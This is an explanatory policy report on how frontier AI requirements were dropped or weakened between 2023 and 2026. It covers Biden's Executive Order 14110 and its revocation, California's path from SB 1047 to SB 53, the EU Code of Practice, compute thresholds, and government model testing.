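# Requirements dropped or weakened in frontier AI governance, 2023 to 2026

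## What counts as dropping or weakening a requirement?

Frontier AI governance is the set of laws, executive orders, official codes and company policies for developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. In October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which included reporting duties for these developers. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since written their own duties. Some cover testing, reporting and publishing safety plans. Others, which never got past bills and drafts, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down or to submit to outside audits.

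President Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict state bill, SB 1047, and a year later signed a milder one, SB 53. The experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI softened some measures and strengthened others over four published versions. Calling any of these changes a weakening takes some care, because only some of the lost duties were ever in force.

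### Models, thresholds and safety frameworks

Most laws on frontier models use training compute to specify which models they cover. Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), that computers perform while a model learns from data. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25, a tenth of SB 53's. The European Commission explains that the Act presumes models above this threshold have high-impact capabilities, which bring duties on systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.

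Compute is a stand-in for capability. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider can in principle check it. SB 53 instructs California's Department of Technology to weigh both qualities, among others, when it recommends changes to the definition. But a company can keep a model just below the threshold, which worries some observers, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* The alternative is to define models by what they can do. Executive Order 14110, as printed in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by whether it performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

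Red-teaming is testing a model by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. A safety framework is a developer's written policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. The leading companies published such frameworks voluntarily before any American law required them, as the California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings. An external evaluation examines the model, while an independent audit examines whether the developer complies with the law or with its own framework.

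### What each kind of text can require

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can impose requirements on a private company only when an agency uses a power it already has under a statute. Executive Order 14110, for example, gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to require information from companies developing dual-use foundation models, according to the law firm Brownstein's chart of the order's deadlines. A later president can withdraw an order without a vote in Congress, and Trump withdrew this one on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the revocation and describes Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which sets up a voluntary review of new models.

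A statute binds the companies it covers until the legislature changes it, a court strikes it down or a higher level of government overrides it. SB 53 is a statute, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) called the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. New York and Illinois now have comparable laws. WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported the Illinois signing in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), all three laws let developers meet some state duties by complying with equivalent federal standards.

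Federal law can override, or preempt, state statutes. A bipartisan draft in Congress would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Presidential disapproval is a lesser threat. Trump warned states in late 2025 not to regulate AI, but Illinois and others were still doing so six months later (Levy, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

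A bill binds nobody until it becomes law. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records that SB 1047 passed the California Senate in May 2024 and the Assembly in August. It became an enrolled bill, the final text that goes to the governor, but Newsom vetoed it in September, so it has no legal force. Bills in Congress usually stop much earlier. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes one example, the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules for frontier developers. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that, by mid-September 2026, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. A draft has less standing than a bill, since its drafters may be circulating it to collect objections.

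The EU Code of Practice is harder to classify. Article 55 of the AI Act, the binding law behind the Code, requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, among other things (text as reproduced by activeMind.legal). The article is general, while the Code details how a company might do these things. A company that signs the Code can point to it as evidence of compliance, but the Commission states that the Code itself "does not impose obligations".

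Signing the Code still affects how a company shows that it complies with the Act. The Commission concentrates its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. According to a separate set of answers from the European Commission, a company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means, is expected to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories may withdraw at any time. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed in full, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It also lists xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, but not Meta. So when the drafters remove a measure from the Code, the duty in the Act remains, but a signatory no longer needs that measure to show that it has met the duty.

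Even a binding duty needs someone to enforce it. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission gained that power.

### Eight ways to weaken a duty

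A requirement has weakened if conduct that would have breached the earlier text complies with the later one, or if the same breach now carries a smaller penalty. Suppose a state has a rule that, before releasing a frontier model, a developer must have an outside laboratory test whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and must not release it if it can. The maximum fine is $10 million.

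If a legislature revokes a rule that requires a developer to run a test, the developer can skip the test from then on, and the date the duty ended is known. Executive Order 14110 ended by revocation. A committee can also delete the rule while it is still a clause in a bill, then pass the rest. This is much harder to notice because the finished statute contains no trace of the clause, so a reader has to compare versions of the bill to find it. SB 53 lost its requirement for independent audits this way in September 2025, one of thirteen narrowing changes listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

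A subtler change replaces the duty to act with a duty to describe. The developer must now publish a document explaining how it approaches testing for biological risk, and it could comply by writing that its own staff run a short test and managers decide what to do with the result. Much of SB 53 has this form. Large developers must publish a framework that "describes how" they approach thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside assessors and other matters. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill prescribed no particular standards for these disclosures. SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company that promises outside testing and then skips it has broken the law. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can revise the promise later if it publishes the new version with a justification.

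The third draft of the EU Code set a fixed security benchmark that required signatories to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against well-resourced thieves outside government. In the final version, each signatory defines and justifies its own security goal, and the earlier benchmark is an optional reference point, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025).

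The rule could also become conditional, so that the developer must arrange the test only if it has reason to suspect a danger. A developer that doesn't look for dangers may then never have to arrange one. Legislators can get a similar result by narrowing a definition, without changing the sentence that sets the requirement. If "frontier model" is redefined as a model from a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a smaller company with an equally capable model needs no test. Amendments to SB 53 raised its revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

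Postponement keeps a rule but delays when it takes effect, sometimes for good reason. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that SB 53's audits would not begin until 2030 because the AI auditing industry was still too young to meet the demand. Delay also gives lawmakers time to reconsider, and the audits were removed from the bill within about two months. The EU has postponed duties too, though not those on frontier models. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes how a 2026 amendment moved the start of most duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category in the Act, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later.

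If the state makes a rule voluntary, it can invite developers to comply but cannot punish those who decline. Under Executive Order 14409, for example, companies may choose to give the government 30 days with a new model before they share it with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers don't take part.

Last, the legislature could leave the wording of the duty unchanged but cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $100,000. Suppose the test costs $1 million and a developer that skips it has a 50% chance of getting caught. The cut lowers the maximum expected fine from $5 million, five times the cost of the test, to $50,000, a twentieth of the cost. A company that considers only the money would then skip the test. Real companies also worry about reputation and lawsuits, so this arithmetic overstates the effect. SB 53's maximum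 penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill became law.

### Weaker than what?

The same law can look weaker or stronger depending on the baseline. SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047, the vetoed bill, and narrower than its own July 2025 text. But California had no frontier AI statute before Newsom signed SB 53, so it is an addition to the law then in force. All three comparisons are correct, and people who argue about SB 53 are often using different ones.

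The baseline for what companies must do is the law in force. SB 1047 never became law, so it imposed no duties on developers. SB 53 is weaker, but since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with civil penalties for violations. Brookings accordingly treats it as turning voluntary commitments into enforceable duties. This does not mean the cuts were necessary for SB 53 to become law, because the bill texts alone do not show whether Newsom would have signed a somewhat stronger bill.

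The failed bill is the right comparison for showing what legislators were willing to consider and then gave up. But the comparison has to be labeled as one with a failed bill because, unlike revoking Executive Order 14110, leaving a clause of SB 1047 out of SB 53 did not remove an existing requirement.

Comparisons with consultation drafts need the most caution, because drafters who ask for extensive comment expect to change their text. The Commission counts more than 1,600 written submissions on the EU Code, and the drafters strengthened some requirements and weakened others. Freshfields found that the final copyright chapter replaced "best efforts" language with firm commitments, and that signatories must keep records of serious incidents for five years, up from three in the third draft. The number of provisions is a poor measure of strength. The safety chapter went from 16 commitments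 to 10, but most of the reduction came from merging commitments and moving technical material to annexes.

"Weaker" here means less demanding, and a less demanding rule can be the better policy. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency, because AI would soon make any detailed rules outdated. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., Carnegie Endowment, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but expects that stronger measures will have to follow. That defense depends on companies disclosing useful information, and Brookings leaves open whether their reports will be informative or drift into boilerplate.

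### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Standing of the text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Order in force | Federal Register |
| 7 February 2024 | SB 1047 introduced in California | Bill | FastDemocracy |
| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Statute, applied in stages | Brookings |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Failed bill | FastDemocracy |
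| November 2024 to March 2025 | First three versions of the EU Code | Consultation drafts | Freshfields |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Revoked order | Congressional Research Service |
| 12 June 2025 | New York legislature passes the RAISE Act, its frontier AI bill | Bill | Brookings |
| 10 July 2025 | Final EU Code published | Voluntary code | Freshfields |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for general-purpose models begin | Binding, no fines yet | European Commission |
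| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Statute | Goodwin |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Statute in force | Goodwin |
| By early April 2026 | New York amends the RAISE Act | Statute | Morrison Foerster |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Order, voluntary for companies | Congressional Research Service |
| Early June 2026 | Federal preemption proposal appears | Draft | Roll Call |
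| 6 July 2026 | Illinois enacts its frontier AI law | Statute | WGLT |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act proposed in Congress | Bill | Ripon Advance |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can fine general-purpose model providers | Binding, with fines | European Commission |
| 17 September 2026 | No AI bill cleared by committee over the summer has reached the House floor | Bills | Saxena |
| December 2026 | California's first review of its frontier definitions nears its 1 January deadline | Duty on the state under SB 53 | AGORA |

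## What did Executive Order 14110 make developers report, and what ended with its revocation?

Executive Order 14110 covered topics from fraud to workers' rights, but only section 4.2 imposed reporting duties on frontier developers. Those duties took effect for companies on 26 January 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the firms it had identified as developing or planning the most capable models. This was two days before the department's 90-day deadline. Trump revoked the order less than a year later.

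### What companies had to disclose

Section 4.2 of the order, as printed in House Document 118-75, required companies to tell the government about their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs against sophisticated attackers. They had to disclose who owned and held the weights of any dual-use foundation model, the order's term for a frontier model, and how they protected the weights. They also had to report red-team results and what they had done to make the model safer.

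The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier to get, could find and exploit software flaws, could use software tools to influence real or virtual events, or could copy or spread itself.

The order did not require companies to run those tests. During this first period it required the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested its model on biological weapons had no result to send. Section 4.2 also set no safety standard for models and gave the government no way to stop a release, so a developer could report an alarming result, release the model the next day and still comply. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, described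 something stricter in an interview published by Carrier Management (2024), saying that the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before the public got them and that "companies need to meet that bar".

### Which models and computers counted

A model met the order's capability-based definition even if the company added safeguards to block dangerous uses. But such a definition is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet, so Biden told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions and supplied compute thresholds to use in the meantime. The department proposed changes to those thresholds in September 2024.

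| Subject of the report | Threshold in the order | Proposal of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Same, but in a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | More than 10^20 operations a second at theoretical maximum, in one data center, with network links above 100 gigabits a second | Same speed, with links above 300 gigabits a second and no single-site condition |

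A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. The reporting requirement therefore let the government learn who had the hardware to train a frontier model, perhaps before anyone had started training one. Companies, other organizations and individuals all had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

The biological threshold, 10^23 operations, was a thousand times lower than the general one. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing power behind AI, found in *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* that the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B had exceeded the biological threshold by a factor of six. Epoch also pointed out that because this threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, a developer could train on a great deal of biological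 data, keep it below half of the total, and face only the general threshold.

### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

A foreign developer might avoid the reporting requirements by renting American computers, so Section 4.2 also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until the department set its own criteria, this category covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and was trained on a cluster above the threshold in the table. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information or lose access. They would also have to check their customers' identities and keep records of names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. California's SB 1047 would have required similar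 customer checks.

The duties for cloud companies had a different legal basis from the developers' reports and never had the same standing. Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives a president powers over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency, in this case over cyberattacks. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers, but only to propose regulations for cloud companies. Mobile World Live, a telecoms news site, reported that the department had issued a draft rule for those companies.

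### Using a defense production law to ask about AI safety

Biden required the developers' reports under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president take steps to ensure that American industry can supply the national defense. The Act allows the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where needed to administer it. That power expressly includes studies of whether industry can support national defense, and BIS has long used it to survey industrial sectors.

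BIS explained its reasoning in the proposed rule, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September. Makers of military vehicles, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI, and frontier models could improve their products. BIS argued that the government therefore needs to know how many American companies can build such models and whether it should stimulate more development. It also needs to know whether the models are reliable, since a failure in a weapon could kill people, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. BIS added that adversaries might use frontier models to develop weapons, so the government needs companies' test results to decide whether to invest in defenses.

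The last step is the most open to objection. Counting clusters and training runs looks like an ordinary study of industrial capacity, but whether a chatbot could help a terrorist is a question about public safety, and Congress wrote this Act to secure supplies. If a possible need for defensive investment is enough to bring a question under the Act, a president could demand safety reports from almost any industry whose products an enemy might misuse. The White House made this objection easier to raise in January 2024 when, according to Fox News, it announced that it had used the Act to "compel" developers to report vital information, "especially AI safety test results".

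The Defense Production Act defines national defense to include homeland security and gives the government broad power to gather information. Section 4.2 used only that power, and did not tell companies what to build or whom to supply. The Act also requires the government to keep companies' answers confidential unless the president determines that withholding them would harm national defense. These points make a reasonable case for the reporting requirement, though a weaker one for red-team results than for computing clusters. But the arrangement was politically weak because Congress had never voted for AI reporting and a new president could stop asking for it.

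The law firm Covington & Burling wrote that BIS's rationale for the reporting requirement could also have serious implications for government contractors. BIS planned to use the answers to judge which models were secure enough for defense products, so a developer's report could affect whether its customers could sell to the military.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The January survey was a single request, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called a pilot. The proposed rule would have required companies to notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the threshold, that they planned for the next six months.

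Suppose a company planned in March to start a large training run in September. It would have to include the run in its 15 April notice, which covered plans up to 15 October. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to respond if BIS wanted something clarified. Once the company had no more such activities, it would still have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

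The questions had to cover the order's three subjects: training activities, weights and red-team results. BIS added a fourth, "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks, which would have let it ask about almost anything relevant. This made the proposed rule somewhat broader than the order, but it still would not have required developers to run tests or delay releases.

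BIS estimated that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. It thought that at most 15 companies, and possibly none, exceeded the thresholds. Split among 15 companies, the total comes to about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November. The department had not finalized it when Trump took office two months later, and no company ever owed a quarterly report under it.

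### What the government learned before January 2025

The Commerce Department announced in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that developers had notified it of their red-team results, plans to train powerful models and large computing clusters. The department did not name the companies or describe their findings. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how detailed they were or whether officials acted on any of them.

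Most of this reporting must have been about plans, or about models below the threshold of 10^26 operations. BIS wrote in September 2024 that training "all or virtually all models in use" had taken fewer operations than that. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Biden signed the order, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. Its highest estimate for any model released before 2025 is 5 × 10^25, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

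The first publicly known model above the threshold was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch estimates that it took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. xAI released it in February 2025, a few weeks after the revocation, but had done the main training earlier. Shilov's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reports that Musk announced at the start of January that this stage was complete and had used ten times as much compute as Grok-2, which implies about 3 × 10^26 operations by Epoch's estimate for Grok-2. So at least one model had very probably exceeded the threshold while the order was still in force. It is not publicly known whether xAI had told the government about it.

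OpenAI's GPT-4.5, also released in February 2025, may have been another. Epoch estimates it at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, but inferred that figure from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the estimate is too low by that factor, the actual figure is 1.4 × 10^26.

Trump revoked the order just as its main threshold was starting to matter. In May 2025, Epoch's median projection was that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The handful of models that the reporting duty could have covered in 2024 therefore understates what its loss meant later. The projection is also a problem for the order's defenders, because a rule aimed at a few very large developers would have spread to many more unless the Commerce Department kept raising the threshold.

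### The revocation and the reasons for it

Executive Order 14148, printed in the Federal Register (2025), revoked Biden's order in one line of a long list. Trump put the total at 78 presidential orders and memoranda in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. His reasons for the whole list concern diversity programs, the border, and climate policies that he said had "overburdened businesses with regulation". Executive Order 14148 mentions AI only when it gives the title of Biden's order.

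Executive Order 14179, issued three days later, gave the reasons specific to AI (Federal Register, 2025). Trump described existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order made it national policy to sustain American dominance in AI for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It required three White House advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that might conflict with the new policy, or propose doing so, and grant any available exemptions in the meantime. The advisers also had 180 days to produce an AI Action Plan.

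Agencies could keep measures that passed the review. The reporting requirement for frontier models might have passed, since BIS had justified it by citing national security and competitiveness, two of the new policy's three aims. Trump gave no reason in either order for ending the reporting requirement in particular.

The complaint about ideology applies more to other parts of Biden's order than to section 4.2. Biden made equity and civil rights one of the order's eight guiding principles, but the reports that section 4.2 required from developers covered training runs, security and dangerous capabilities. Trump could have revoked the equity and civil rights provisions and kept the reporting requirement.

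BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours is evidence against the charge that the order was a barrier, at least if "barrier" means paperwork. Companies that could afford a training run of 10^26 operations could afford two months of an employee's time. Under section 4.2, the government also could not use the reports to hold up a product. But BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive", and a leak of training plans or security measures could help a competitor or a thief. A company might also reasonably fear that officials who collected its test results would next want to set limits on them. Nobody had proposed such limits under section 4.2, so that fear is a better reason to oppose them than to end the reports.

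Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, said when it proposed the rule that reporting would help the government understand the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems. By May 2026 the Trump administration wanted much the same information. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that officials wanted to understand the security implications of powerful models before they reached the market, and called this a sharp change from the earlier approach. The remaining disagreement is over whether companies should have to provide the information.

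### What ended, what lapsed and what survived

The revocation on 20 January 2025 ended the instruction to collect reports from developers "on an ongoing basis". It also removed most of the purpose of the proposed rule, which was meant to carry out the order. But the legal power behind both remains, because Trump did not revoke the 2012 order that delegates the Defense Production Act's information powers to the Commerce Department, and no executive order can repeal the Act. BIS could send developers another mandatory survey without a new law.

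The order behind the cloud duties also remained. Biden had based those duties on an executive order about foreign users of American cloud services, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The list of revoked orders starts with the next-numbered order, so it does not include this one.

| Measure | Standing before 20 January 2025 | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on training, weights, red-teaming and clusters | In force through the 2024 survey | Ended with the order |
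| Quarterly reports | Proposed rule | Lapsed, never final |
| Reports on foreign cloud customers' training runs | Draft rule | Lost their basis in Biden's order; Trump's 2021 order remained |
| Information powers of the Defense Production Act | Statute in force | Unchanged |
| Government testing of new models | Voluntary agreements with two developers | Continued under CAISI, with more companies |
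| DNA screening as a condition of federal research funds | Condition under Biden's order | Renewed by a later Trump order |

The last row shows that the administration did not reject everything in Biden's order. According to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Trump's Executive Order 14292 renewed a provision requiring researchers who receive federal funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The Action Plan called for enforcing this rule rather than relying on researchers' word. But the rule places duties only on laboratories and their suppliers, not on AI developers.

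### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

For frontier models, the most important thing to survive the revocation was the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. The Commerce Department had set it up within NIST after Biden signed the order. In 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and by October it had completed its first pre-release test of a new model. A national security memorandum from Biden then made the institute the center of the government's work on testing advanced models. Trump put all of Biden's national security memoranda under review on the first day of his new term.

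In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that censorship and regulation had long been used "under the guise of national security", and assigned the renamed body to evaluate commercial AI systems for security risks while supporting American innovation. The change removed no legal duty, because the institute had never had the power to compel developers to do anything.

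CAISI kept testing models and added partners. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated their 2024 agreements to match the Action Plan's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Executive Order 14409 added another voluntary review a month later.

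These agreements can provide better evidence about a model than section 4.2 of Biden's order did. The order made companies report the results of their own tests, while CAISI's staff can examine an unreleased model themselves. But companies can decline to take part. Testing a finished model also comes too late to show who is planning a large training run or where the biggest clusters are, and it need not reveal how well a company protects its weights. Biden's order let the government demand all of this information.

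The public can see little of the newer arrangement either. The Commerce Department posted details of the three May agreements on its website and later took the page down, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*. The page had described tests for vulnerability to cyberattack, military misuse and other national security flaws.

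## How did California get from SB 1047 to SB 53?

Biden's order made frontier developers report the safety tests they ran, but didn't require them to run any. On 7 February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a much stricter bill, SB 1047. As introduced, it would have made developers judge a model's safety before training it, according to DLA Piper's *California’s SB-1047* (2024). By the end of August, the Legislature had dropped both that requirement and the new regulator Wiener had proposed. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and follow them.

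### Judging a model before training it

The March 2024 version required developers to decide whether they could make a "positive safety determination", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). To make one, a developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A hazardous capability was the capacity to make certain disasters much easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for changes that outsiders might make to the finished model. It then had to certify its conclusion, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator.

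A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model, but only under safeguards, including protection against theft, the ability to shut the model down, and a safety and security protocol (the bill's term for a safety framework). The developer could not start training if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone would use the model to cause a critical harm.

An April text, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), replaced the determination with a "limited duty exemption". By June, claiming the exemption was optional and required only "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce still called the exemption a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model before training it, and concluded that the bill would stop companies from training frontier models altogether. The complaint about timing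 was fair, but the conclusion was wrong, because a company without the exemption could still train a model under the safeguards.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that complaint and abolished the exemption (*SB 1047*, 2024). It also saw little sense in exempting some models entirely when the bill assumed that all models above a certain size were inherently risky. Developers no longer had to predict what an untrained model could do. But the bill became stricter for companies that would have qualified for the exemption, because they now needed a protocol and a risk assessment like everyone else.

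The committee also made outside audits compulsory from 2028 and closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model onto different machines and treat the copy as an exempt "derivative".

### Anthropic's requests and the August amendments

Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July that it would support SB 1047 only with substantial changes. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a developer for large penalties over an inadequate protocol even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too young a field for this, and that a state agency might punish companies for neglecting precautions that didn't work. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

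Anthropic proposed letting each company write its own protocol. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against companies that failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its defective protocol had contributed to it.

Wiener's amendments of 15 August met many of these requests. Nathan Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors.

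| Subject | Before August | Anthropic's request | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Abolish the division | Existing Government Operations Agency under a nine-member board |
| Yearly certification | Under penalty of perjury | Remove perjury | Signed statement, no new criminal penalty |
| Fines on developers | Possible without harm | Keep for missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophe | For most violations, only after harm or an imminent risk to public safety |
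| Standard | Reasonable assurance | Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Reasonable care, with the protocol as a factor |
| Publication of protocols | Sent to the division | Publish with redactions | Published with redactions |
| Public, uniform price lists | Required | Remove | Removed |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Remove | Kept |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |

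The Government Operations Agency would have taken over only some of the abolished division's work, namely updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. The division would also have reviewed developers' certifications every year and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required developers to send yearly statements to the Attorney General, but it did not require anyone to review them.

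The new standard of care shifted the focus from the result to the developer's conduct. Suppose a company tests a model as thoroughly as current methods allow, releases it, and then learns that an unusual series of prompts makes the model good at attacking power grids. Under the earlier text, a court could ask whether the company's protocol had provided reasonable assurance against such a model. Under reasonable care, the court would ask whether a careful developer would have found the problem. Calvin defended the change by arguing that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm.

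To decide whether a company had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, how the protocol compared with those of rivals, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. The comparison could have helped a careless company if its rivals were careless too. But the Legislature made all four factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could still have found that the whole industry was doing too little.

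The Legislature restricted fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act against a company that had no safety protocol. Under the enrolled bill, the state could have fined such a company only if the violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, though the Attorney General could have sought a court order without either.

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The company still worried about the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and about the binding rules for auditors.

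The amendments did not win over many other critics. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems". *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* (Andrews) reports that Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle AI safety. Wiener replied that Congress had not acted, and that California would never have passed its data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, three organizations that support open-source AI, objected to vague definitions and to compute thresholds that they expected to become obsolete.

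### Newsom's veto and the sponsors' replies

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". This criticism applied to the enrolled bill, which would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train. But extending the bill to cheaper models would have burdened smaller companies, and Newsom also warned against holding back innovation.

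Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said it applied stringent standards to even the "most basic functions" if the system was large. This is a good argument about harms that depend on the setting, such as bias in hiring. It is weaker for weapons, because a general chatbot that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if almost all of its users want help with their email.

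Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, according to the senator's office in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Someone who wanted a law based on risk rather than size could consistently make both complaints, but Newsom did not explain how such a law would identify the risky models.

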